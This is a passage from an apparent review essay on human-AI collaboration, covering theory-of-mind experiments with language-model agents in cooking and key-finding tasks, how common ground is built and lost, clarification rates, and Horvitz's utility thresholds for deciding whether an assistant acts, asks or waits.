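| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – | 71% | – |

With worked examples, the two stronger models scored about as well as people, as Saad and colleagues conclude, but the students they were compared with had no such examples. Given the same information as the students, GPT-4o found the right goal in half the scenarios, while the students found it in four-fifths. GPT-4o could make these inferences once someone had demonstrated them and told it to look for a hidden goal, but a person giving instructions at work will rarely do either. The test is also small, so GPT-4o's lead over the students with this help amounts to about one scenario in 20.

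In one case, the principal stood at a red door and asked for "a red key for this door", but two red doors blocked the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls made the other key inaccessible. The students had most trouble with a grid that held two red keys, one within reach and one behind a blue door. The principal was already on the way to a blue key, so the agent only had to fetch the red key within reach. Only 56% of the students recognised the principal's goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both inferred the plan after seeing the worked examples.

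The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. GPT-4o with the basic prompt labelled all 20 as unclear, and even with worked examples it mislabelled five of the eight clear ones. An agent that used these labels to decide when to ask questions would ask far too often.

### Cooking with a person in real time

The principal in the key-and-door task gives one instruction and then waits, but most joint work leaves less time to think. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A person and the agent each controlled a cook and made three kinds of burger, which earned 15 to 25 points each. They lost 10 points for each missed or wrong order. Beef left on the heat set the pan on fire, and the cooks could block each other in the narrow aisles.

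The agent used GPT-4o mini and fixed rules that let it keep cooking while it waited for the model's output. In one version, the model regularly reviewed the game so far and wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, with advice on how to adapt. In one description, the model wrote that the player seemed to put urgent orders first, liked to start with the bread and might not follow the agent's suggestions. The other version lacked this step.

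Every participant played three games with each version. The researchers also divided participants into four groups, in which both parties could send messages, only the person could, only the agent could, or neither could. The person sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need beef", and the agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words. After removing incomplete and passive games, the researchers had data from 68 of 80 people. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

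| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Theory of mind made no significant difference to the score in any group, but messaging lowered it. Teams that could not send messages scored highest, and teams in which both parties could send them scored lowest, by about the value of one burger. Teams with two-way messaging also averaged 0.77 more failures (such as missed orders and fires) per game than teams in which only the person could send messages.

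The harm from messaging may have come more from reading messages than from sending them. Participants steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message, which they complained got in the way of cooking. But most sent less than one message per game on average, so the clicking cannot have taken much time. Most participants who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead, and some noticed that its words and actions did not match. The experiment shows that text messages of this kind did not suit a fast task in which both parties could already see everything, but it is weak evidence against communication where one party knows something the other does not.

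Theory of mind had a clearer effect on how people felt. They agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the extra step, although nobody had told them which version they were playing with. The effect was small to moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation). They also felt they understood the agent slightly better (*d* of 0.18). In their comments, people tended to judge the agent's understanding by its actions, such as whether it took on a different job from theirs. Feeling understood may affect whether someone keeps working with an agent, but it did not increase the number of burgers served in this experiment.

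Using each person's best score reduces the influence of early games in which people were still learning. It also limits the result somewhat, because it leaves out games that went badly, when an attentive partner might have helped most.

### Thinking slowly while acting fast

One possible reason for the lack of effect on scores is that the model's insights came too late or were never turned into actions. Largely the same team explored this in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their system, DPT-Agent, is named after dual process theory, the idea that people think with a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one.

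DPT-Agent's fast part is a finite-state machine, a set of rules that determines the next action from the current situation. It can always act at once. The slow part is a language model that works in the background. It infers what the person is doing, reviews what has gone well or badly, and then writes short pieces of code that change the rules. If the model takes ten seconds to conclude that the person prefers to cook the beef, the agent can chop lettuce in the meantime and then leave the beef to the person.

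Speed matters a great deal in this task. When language models controlled a single cook directly, small models reacted quickly but did little useful work, and large ones often acted too late. All of them did worse than the fixed rules alone. In a later test with a partner, OpenAI's o3-mini model at its highest reasoning setting scored −43 under ReAct, a common way of running agents, and contributed to none of the burgers served. The same model scored 66 in DPT-Agent without theory of mind.

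To test theory of mind separately, the researchers paired 68 people with four agents, including DPT-Agent with and without that component. With it, the agent averaged 111.5 points on one kitchen layout and 160.6 on another, compared with 103.2 and 152.0 without it. The researchers call this improvement significant, but the standard errors, which indicate the uncertainty in each average, are between 5 and 8 points, and the ranges overlap. The results therefore suggest a modest benefit but do not establish one. Comparing each participant's scores across the agents might give a firmer answer, since everyone played with all four.

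People ranked the full agent highest for cooperation on the first layout, but on the second they ranked the version without theory of mind higher, even though it scored slightly lower. That version did a somewhat larger share of the work, and the researchers suggest that people may like partners who work more.

The team also tried 17 models and settings with simple rule-based partners that could each do only one job. Adding theory of mind raised the score for ten and lowered it for seven. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model gained nearly 18 points, while DeepSeek-V3 lost more than 8. The researchers think some models may be too weak at this kind of reasoning to benefit. A wrong belief about a partner can be worse than none, because the agent then adapts to a partner unlike the one it has.

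Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, report a far larger effect in another version of the game. Their agent first infers what the partner knows about the task, then how the partner works, and finally what the partner intends to do. It scored 121, 101 and 104 on three kitchen layouts, but only 44, 23 and 9 without this reasoning. However, the human player followed a fixed strategy, and each condition had only five runs. A rival agent without the three-stage reasoning still scored 99, 60 and 87, so a decent score did not depend on it. The agent's slow system also consists entirely of this reasoning, so removing it seems to leave a small, fast model to decide alone. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing a more capable model rather than from losing an understanding of the partner.

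### When the depth of reasoning does not match

Better reasoning about a partner can also fail because the partner is reasoning too. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that differ in how many steps of this reasoning they perform. An agent at depth 0 ignores its partner's thinking, and each deeper agent assumes its partner is one level below it, as in interactive POMDPs.

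Their simplest task shows how this goes wrong. Two agents each choose A or B, at the same time and without communicating. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A. An agent at depth 0 sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. An agent at depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

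Two agents at depth 1 therefore both stay, each waiting for the other to move, and clash in every round. Two at depth 0 also keep clashing, because both switch. An agent at depth 0 and one at depth 1 separate at once, because the first switches and the second stays. Over 15 rounds, pairs whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0, including pairs at depths 0 and 2, where both agents switch but for different reasons. Mu and colleagues call depths that differ by one "aligned", which can mislead because two agents with equal depth then count as misaligned.

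Aligned pairs also finished faster in harder tasks. In a grid where two agents had to reach their goals without blocking each other, aligned pairs needed about six steps, while other pairs averaged between 23 and the limit of 30. In a symmetrical *Overcooked* kitchen, aligned pairs finished in 44 to 51 steps, while other pairs averaged between 84 and the limit of 100. Runs that reached this limit counted as failures.

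Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tries to find the right depth as it plays. It simulates three partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2, and records how often each one correctly predicts the real partner. One version of the agent then uses the best predictor, while another picks a predictor at random, favoring those that have done well. Both choose an action that fits the prediction. With partners of fixed depth, both versions earned between 70 and 75 points in the choice game. When two agents that always used the best predictor played each other, they earned 0 because they kept revising their views in the same way at the same time. Two that chose partly at random earned 68 because chance eventually made their revisions differ.

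All the partners in these experiments were artificial. A person may reason more deeply in one situation than another, or follow a habit, and people seldom have to rely on a partner's last move alone. Mu and colleagues also found conditions in which depth of reasoning matters less. They gave the agents three options, so that whichever one the partner chose, two would fit, and they made the language model's choices more random. Mismatched pairs then scored between 40 and 66, and one aligned pair fell to 46. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In mixed pairings in the kitchen, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, averaged 49 steps, about the same as the adaptive agents, which averaged 48 and 49.

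### What a team's score measures

Nobody can score in Mu and colleagues' choice game without fitting in with the partner, but a cook in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 burger kitchen could make a whole burger alone because the layout did not require cooperation. This difference affects how to read the results because, as Biswas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who is Helping Whom?*, a high team score need not show that the team cooperated. They propose analysing the interdependence of team members.

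The 2024 and 2025 kitchen studies report each cook's share of the work, but that share does not show whether the cooks depended on each other. A beef burger takes five countable steps: cooking the beef, using it, adding bread, fetching a plate and serving. If a person and an agent each make one burger alone, the agent does five of the ten steps, or 50%. Suppose another team makes two burgers together. The agent does the first three steps of one and the last two of the other, and the person does the rest. The agent's share is still 50%, and the team's score is the same. Klein and colleagues would recognise only the second team's work as joint activity, because each cook needed the other to finish a burger.

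If many teams mostly worked side by side, theory of mind may not have raised scores because a better model of the partner could do little more than help the agent keep out of the way. A higher score would not have proved that theory of mind helped, either, because an agent could also raise the score by cooking faster. A better experiment would use tasks that neither partner can finish alone and record which partner's actions made the other's possible.

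### Whether the AI needs theory of mind

Yin and colleagues think the search for theory of mind in AI is misguided. They argue that a language model reproduces statistical patterns from human writing, and that passing a test designed for children does not mean it understands other people as a child does. In their view, collaboration requires systems that help people and AI adapt to each other, and the AI does not need theory of mind for this. They cite the 2024 kitchen experiment, in which theory of mind did not improve the team's score and two-way messages sometimes made it worse.

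Part of the disagreement is over what "theory of mind" means. Yin and colleagues reserve the term for something grounded in lived experience, but they accept that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour could have it "in a narrow technical sense". The narrow sense is the one that matters for a handover, as in the earlier example of a car that estimates whether its driver has seen a pedestrian.

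The kitchen experiment also supports Yin and colleagues less than they suggest. Teams with two-way messaging scored about the same with and without theory of mind, so their low scores are evidence about messaging. Yin and colleagues consider people's sense that they understood the agent to be what really mattered in the experiment, but the component that modelled the person slightly improved that sense.

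Their argument is stronger as an explanation of why the scores barely moved, but the evidence that people were compensating for less perceptive partners is thin. If people do work around such partners, theory of mind should help more when the partner cannot adapt. The 2024 researchers did find a gap of about 20 points, 136 against 115.5, when they tested their agent with a rule-based teammate. They call it significant, but each average comes from only ten games, and the scores varied so much that chance could account for the gap. In the 2025 study, when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, theory of mind added about 8 points with people but only about 3 with rule-based partners.

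Adaptation can also fail when neither side models how the other adapts. The two adaptive agents that scored 0 in the choice game both adjusted to their partner in every round. In the key-and-door task, the principal could have adapted by asking for both keys, but a person who has not noticed the second door would not know to do that. The agent then has to infer or ask what the person is trying to reach.

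## How common ground is built, lost and repaired

If a person has noticed one locked door and an assistant has noticed two, they lack common ground. Theory of mind helps one party guess what the other knows, but building common ground takes work from both, because each also has to give the other evidence of what it has noticed and understood.

### What the parties share

Klein and colleagues begin with two anaesthetists during an operation on a cerebral aneurysm. The attending anaesthetist, who was in charge, left during a quiet period to check on another case. While he was away, the patient's heart rate fell. The resident paged him and treated the problem, but the treatment pushed the rate too high. The attending saw the fast rate on the monitors as he walked back in and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic," inviting an explanation. The resident replied, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic."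 Tachycardia is an abnormally fast heartbeat and bradycardia an abnormally slow one, so the resident was explaining that the rate had first been too slow, which is the greater danger in this operation.

Herbert Clark divides common ground into three parts, and this exchange drew on all of them. Initial common ground is what the parties bring with them, such as general knowledge, the conventions of the work and what they know of each other's habits. Both anaesthetists knew the two terms and which condition was worse. The public events so far are the history of the activity that the parties know they share. The attending had missed the fall in heart rate, and the resident filled that gap in a few words. The current state of the activity is what the parties can perceive now, in this case the patient and the monitors.

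Nobody can check that every remark has been fully understood. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises Clark and Susan Brennan's account, in which people treat a contribution as shared once they have enough evidence of understanding for their current purpose. Friends chatting may accept a nod, while people negotiating a contract will test each other's understanding more thoroughly. Exchanging control between a driver and a car presumably requires strong evidence too.

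People also try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask questions, because composing a perfect one would take longer. In experiments that began in the 1960s, pairs of people repeatedly described unfamiliar shapes to each other. As they went on, they settled on shorter and shorter names and needed fewer corrections.

Clark describes the evidence for understanding as a ladder. The recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Reaching a higher rung is good evidence of having reached the lower ones, so someone who acts on a message has probably understood it. Inferring a higher rung from a lower one is risky, because a person can receive a message without reading it, or read it without understanding it.

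### Shared mental models

Human-factors researchers often describe common ground in terms of shared mental models. A mental model is the simplified understanding that a person uses to explain and predict how something works. Team members share one when they understand the task and each other's roles in similar ways, which helps them anticipate each other's needs. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, reports that human teams perform better when they establish and maintain such models.

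*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) equates the shared mental models of well-trained military teams with Clark's initial common ground. That seems partly right, but common ground also requires the parties to know that they share an understanding. Two pilots from the same flying school may understand an engine failure in the same way before they meet, but neither can rely on the other's understanding until they learn where the other trained. Mental models also change slowly, so they leave out much of what matters from minute to minute, such as a fall in a patient's heart rate.

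Shared mental models are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers can ask people about their understanding, but the answers cover only what the researchers think to ask, and people are not fully reliable judges of their own thinking. Asking can also change the answer, since a question about how far operators trust an AI may make them more sceptical of it. Researchers can instead infer mental models from behaviour, but workload, stress and fatigue affect behaviour as well. People can also complete tasks with inaccurate models, like calculator users who press "clear" many more times than they need to. Two teammates who behave alike may therefore understand the task differently.

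Researchers studying human-AI teams must also decide which part of the software counts as its model of the team. The 2022 review concludes that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures are limiting progress on the idea. Common ground is easier to study because researchers can count what the parties say and do to check their understanding, although a party can do these things without understanding anything.

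### How a misunderstanding grows

Klein and colleagues consider some loss of common ground inevitable, because team members see different information and interpret it differently. One pattern is so common that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Party A assumes that party B knows something. B does not know it and is unaware that there is anything to find out, so B never asks. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation. A then interprets B's actions based on that assumption and explains away anything odd, so the error grows until something happens that A cannot explain.

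Bayes' rule can explain A's mistake. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B knows. If an uninformed B would ask about half the time, A should raise that estimate to 89% when B stays silent. But if an uninformed B would never ask, because B doesn't know enough to ask, silence is equally likely whether or not B knows, and A's estimate should stay at 80%.

A direct question can also fail. In a flight simulation, the fuel gauge showed a leak in one wing, and the crew suspected that the gauge was faulty. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When they watched the recording afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling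 badly, as the captain had expected it would with a real leak. But he had assumed that the others knew about the leak, and thought the captain was asking whether he could keep the aircraft level.

The same pattern can spoil a handover. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, an airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control centre rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed because he assumed the centre knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other flights, did not know about the reversal. The storms trapped the aircraft, and when it began to run low on fuel, the crew flew through them to land.

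Giving everyone the same information does not ensure common ground. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which the command post had a large shared display of the battlefield. A brigade commander heard about a critical event on his radio and saw it appear on the display, but he could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed to point it out. The display had put the event in front of the staff member, which is only the lowest level of Clark's ladder, and did not show the commander whether the staff member had reached a higher one.

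Teams often guard against such errors by having the recipient repeat a message back. Klein and colleagues doubt that this generally works well. In one of their examples, a speaker asked an assistant to send a colleague "the presentation" he had given in Scotland. The assistant sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she didn't think of a text file as part of a presentation. If she had reported sending the presentation, the speaker might well have been satisfied. Klein and colleagues think it would have helped more if the speaker had explained that the colleague was going to run the same session in Vienna.

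### Common ground as a substitute for modelling the partner

Researchers disagree about whether common ground depends on theory of mind. Some argue that people share a piece of knowledge only if each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on through several levels. Clark thinks people mostly manage without this. Drivers in the same country keep to the same side of the road without considering each other's beliefs, and wonder what another driver is thinking only when a car comes towards them on the wrong side.

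*Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) describes a simulation built on Clark's view. Two software agents play a cooperative card game with 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99. They take turns placing at least two cards on piles that count either up or down, and try to use up the whole deck. They cannot communicate or see each other's hands. If one agent plays a 60 on a rising pile, its partner can no longer put a 59 there, so each has to anticipate the other.

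Each agent watches how readily its partner plays extra cards and adjusts its own play to suit. Once its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments no longer affect the score, it assumes that common ground exists and stops adjusting. The agents played 100 rounds of 50 games and reached scores of 87 to 90. Those that adapted to each other did significantly better than agents that played only for themselves, although the reported statistics imply a gap of only about 2.6 points. Scores held steady after both agents had stopped adjusting, even though neither modelled its partner any further.

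That last result is less surprising than it may look, because two agents with fixed strategies have little reason to score differently from one set of shuffled decks to the next. The modelling they gave up was also very simple, since each agent tracked its partner's playing style and not its beliefs. The simulation included no people, and no agent changed its goal partway through.

If one agent wrongly concluded that the two had reached common ground, and stopped adjusting while its partner was still changing, the pair gradually drifted back towards each playing for itself. The agent could reverse the drift only by modelling its partner again, but it had stopped looking for signs that it needed to. Common ground can save a team a lot of reasoning, but at least one member still has to notice when it has been lost.

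### Building common ground with a language model

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether a person and a language model build common ground as two people would. They adapted a puzzle that earlier researchers had used with human pairs. The Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. The Worker, who cannot see the target, has to pick those four out of 24 pieces, many of which look alike, and arrange them to match. The partners communicate by text. After a practice round, they solve four puzzles that use the same pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that remembers which pieces matter and what to call them should improve.

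Forty people each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a partner, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. The other pairs communicated only in words.

Pairs with the shared picture matched the target significantly more often (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001). Neither group became significantly more accurate over the four puzzles, although Poelitz and colleagues had expected the pairs to learn. In earlier experiments, human pairs who lacked a shared view made up for it by describing things in more detail and asking more questions. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with the picture as without it, and without it they less often asked for clarification or corrected each other.

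Two exchanges in the message logs may explain why. In one puzzle without the picture, a human Worker asked whether a piece was in the right place. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then gave the next instruction without asking the Worker to describe what they had done. In the other, a human Helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

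People did most of the adapting. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it referred to pieces by ID numbers that the Helper could not see. Many Helpers began using the numbers too, and then had to remember them or ask for a list. The model kept using phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

With only ten people in each combination of role and view, the study could easily have missed a modest learning effect. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. No human pairs did the same task by text, so some of the differences from earlier experiments may come from typing instead of talking. The benefit of the shared picture is the firmest result, and it is consistent with the brigade commander's difficulty. His display showed the event but not his subordinate's response to it, while the picture showed the Helper how the Worker had acted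 on the last instruction.

### How often people and models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often people and language models ask for clarification, the most obvious way to repair common ground. They used two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, from WildChat and Bing Chat, and a third, MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. They labelled the purpose of each turn with GPT-4o mini, after checking its labels against their own on a sample.

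| | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that correct or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-up requests for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as language models did. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than people to clarify, but that figure compares models with their users, who have a different role in the conversation. The other rows are better evidence of a difference. Human assistants asked far more follow-up questions relative to their users and seldom gave unrequested information, and their users had less to correct. This comparison is still rough because, as Shaikh and colleagues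 caution, people brought somewhat different tasks to the three services.

One misunderstanding also tended to follow another. In WildChat, users were dealing with a misunderstanding in 12% of first turns, but in 30% of the turns that came right after such a turn. Early failures may cause later ones, as in the breakdown Klein and colleagues describe. But the pattern could also arise because difficult requests go wrong repeatedly.

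Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. A model should ask a question when the request needs one and otherwise just answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always answered when no question was needed, but took the right kind of initiative in about 2% of the other cases. A small Llama model's score rose to 54% when a separate program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted the model to ask about them.

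The test has a weak basis because a similar program chose the requests by predicting how users would respond, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. The Llama model may have improved partly because the two programs are similar. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are poor evidence of how often current models ask.

A study of human builders suggests that asking more often is not always better. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 conversations from the video game *Minecraft*, in which an Architect who can see a target structure tells a Builder how to make it. The Builders asked 182 clarification questions. They asked about the task, for instance whether they were going to repeat a pattern on the other side, and almost never because a word such as "that" could refer to two things. Language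 models given the same conversations asked more questions about ambiguous references and fewer about the task. Models that reasoned step by step asked more questions, and more relevant ones.

The models' questions would sometimes have saved work. When an Architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the human Builder went ahead and later had to make extensive changes, while a model asked which way to mirror the blocks. But human Builders also checked their understanding, often by placing some blocks and then asking "like that?", which no model did. Acting first is an easy way to check an instruction in *Minecraft*, because the Architect can see a wrong block at once and the Builder can easily remove it. It would be a poor way for an automated car to find out whether its driver was ready to steer. A count of questions doesn't capture this difference between tasks, or the effort of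 stopping to answer each question.

### Agents that repair a team's understanding

An agent that wants to repair a misunderstanding first has to find out which part of the common ground has failed. Wray and colleagues give an example from air defence, in which a human operator and a software agent direct friendly aircraft. The agent plans to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one, but the operator orders the friendly aircraft to fly a patrol instead. The operator may not have noticed the suspicious aircraft, in which case the two differ in their understanding of the current state. The operator may know that someone has already targeted it, an event that the agent missed. Or new tactics may allow the team to ignore aircraft that are not heading its way, while the agent still follows the old ones. The agent should point out the aircraft in the first case, but in the other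 two the agent needs correcting.

Wray and colleagues hypothesize that an agent could better tell these cases apart if it kept separate records of what it knows, what its teammate probably knows and what it believes they share. The kitchen example similarly has separate entries for the AI's beliefs and the person's, and this proposal adds a third for common ground.

MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a system, built by MIT researchers, that does something similar for a whole team. The system watches the members and infers their plans and what they believe about each other's plans. If the plans are incompatible, it can tell members about each other's intentions, give instructions or ask a question. In a search for disaster victims, it might tell one rescuer that another has already gone to a certain room, or warn the team that nobody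 is covering part of the building. In a simulation where a robot had to fetch the right container for a person's drink, the system corrected the robot's mistaken belief about what the person wanted. MIT AeroAstro gives no figures for how much teams benefit. The system chooses among possible beliefs specified in advance, so it could not yet recognise a misunderstanding that its designers had not thought of.

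The MIT work was partly funded by ASIST, DARPA's programme of AI advisers. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) analysed the messages that six of these advisers sent to human teams on simulated rescue missions in *Minecraft*. The advisers could follow what the players did but did not know where the victims were. About 30% of their messages were encouragement, such as "Great job". Another 14% mainly described what a player seemed to be thinking or needing, for example by telling a player that they appeared to need help with a critically injured victim.

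Teams that received more messages of this second kind scored lower (r = −0.286) and rescued fewer critical victims (r = −0.242). Williams and colleagues suggest that the messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of each other. But the correlations are fairly weak, and the first accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Causation may also run the other way, since an adviser has more reason to say that somebody needs help when a team is struggling. The share of an adviser's messages that described players' states of mind had almost no relation to the score (r = −0.076), which fits this explanation better than the idea that such messages do harm.

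The content of the messages may matter more than their number. Telling a player that they are struggling with a victim adds nothing to the common ground, because they already know it. Williams and colleagues contrast this with a message that advised a player to coordinate with the medic, who seemed to be treating victims in the order he found them, regardless of how badly hurt they were. They think this message could have been more useful because it told the player something they might have missed about a teammate and suggested what to do about it.

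## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave the decision to the person

The AI advisers in the *Minecraft* rescue missions could only send messages, so when one misjudged a player, the team lost little more than a moment's attention. An AI that can also act for a person can do more harm if it guesses wrong and more good if it guesses right. How sure it should be before it acts depends on the size of the possible harm and benefit.

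### Acting or waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz turned this trade-off into a rule. A person either has a particular goal or does not, and the AI either acts on that goal or waits, which gives four possible outcomes. The designer assigns each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person. Horvitz writes u(A,G) for the utility of acting when the person has the goal, and u(¬A,G) for the utility of waiting when the person has the goal, where ¬ means "not".

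If p is the probability that the person has the goal, the expected utilities are:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

An AI could get p from inverse planning or, in simpler cases, from the words of a message. Acting and waiting are equally good when the two lines are equal. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

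The top line of the formula is the harm done by acting when the person didn't want it, and the other bracket is the benefit of acting when they did. The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the harm plus the benefit. If the two are equal, the AI should act whenever the goal is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should act only when it is at least 90% sure of the goal.

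Suppose a calendar assistant reads an email that mentions lunch on Friday and has to decide whether to add the lunch to the person's calendar. If the person wants it added, acting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.4, because they will have to make the entry themselves. If they don't want it, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting 0.9. The benefit of acting when they want the entry is therefore 0.6, and the harm when they don't is 0.7. The assistant should act when p, the probability that they want the entry, is above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

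Horvitz points out that the utilities change with the person's situation. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come. If that lowers the value of waiting from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold for acting falls to 0.47. An unwanted window on the screen is more disruptive to someone concentrating on other work. If that lowers the value of unwanted action from 0.2 to 0, the threshold rises to 0.60.

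### Adding a question

The assistant could also ask whether to make the entry. If the person wants it, a question is slightly worse than simply doing it, because they have to reply. If they don't, a question is much better than an entry they have to delete. In the example, asking is worth 0.85 and 0.7:

| | Goal present | Goal absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 |

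There are now two thresholds, and the same formula gives both. Compared with waiting, asking lowers the value by 0.2 if the goal is absent and raises it by 0.45 if it is present, so asking becomes better once the probability that the goal is present exceeds 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. Compared with asking, acting lowers the value by 0.5 if the goal is absent and raises it by 0.15 if it is present, so acting becomes better above 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. Between these thresholds, the assistant should ask. At a probability of 0.5, for instance, the expected value is 0.775 for asking, 0.65 for waiting and 0.6 for acting.

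With these utilities, the careful AI in the kitchen would ask the person whether they were looking for a plate, because it put the probability of "plate" at 0.74. The less careful AI would say nothing, because it put the probability at 0.10.

A question costs a busy person more, whatever the answer. The next table subtracts this extra cost from both of the utilities for asking:

| Extra cost of a question | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
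|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 and 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | never | 0.54 |

The asking range shrinks from both ends until it disappears, leaving the assistant with the original choice between acting and waiting. A busy person therefore gets fewer questions but more unapproved actions. At a probability of 0.7, the assistant would ask someone with time to spare but act without asking someone who was busy. This is reasonable only if mistakes harm the busy person no more than usual. If an unwanted entry is worth 0 instead of 0.2, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by an extra 0.10, the assistant should still ask at probabilities up to about 0.71.

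The thresholds also work only if p is accurate. If the assistant estimates p at 0.8 but people in such cases want the entry only 60% of the time, it will act, with an expected utility of 0.68, when asking would have had an expected utility of 0.79. Systematic errors in reading a partner, such as mistaking a habit for a goal, therefore lead to unwanted actions even if the designer has chosen every utility well.

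### LookOut

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user or acted, depending on how the probability compared with the two thresholds. Users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

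When LookOut went ahead, it worked out a date and time from the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct or save. If it could not identify an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month. A user who sees roughly the right week has less to undo than one who finds an appointment at the wrong hour, so the program could act at a lower probability.

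LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message. Horvitz had recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. The program used this curve to set the delay. It could also learn from each user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling.

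Horvitz describes the design in detail but gives no figures for how much time it saved. Scheduling mistakes were also unlikely to do much harm, since the worst likely outcome was an unwanted draft appointment.

### Learning to defer

Horvitz's rule concerns what the person wants. In other tasks the goal is clear, but it is unclear whether the AI or the person would make the better decision. Learning to defer trains a system to judge this case by case. The system learns from past cases with known answers and a record of what people decided in each. It can answer a case itself or pass it to the person. During training, it is penalized for its own mistakes when it answers and for the person's mistakes when it defers, sometimes with an added penalty for using the person's time.

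In an invented example, half of a clinic's scans show common conditions, which the AI identifies correctly 95% of the time and the doctor 85%. The other half show rare conditions, which the AI identifies correctly 65% of the time and the doctor 80%. Alone, the AI would average 80% and the doctor 82.5%. A system that kept the common cases and deferred to the doctor on the rare ones would reach 87.5%.

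Learning to defer compares the system's chance of being right with the doctor's, because a system that deferred whenever it was unsure would also hand over cases that the doctor finds even harder. This comparison requires a model of the person, though a much simpler one than a model of their goals and beliefs.

Relying only on records of past decisions can be a problem because people were usually paying attention when they made them. A system trained on alert test drivers would have rated the Tempe operator highly even while she was looking at her phone. Deferring only the rare cases to a person can also change their performance, because they lose practice with the common ones and may find the work more tiring.

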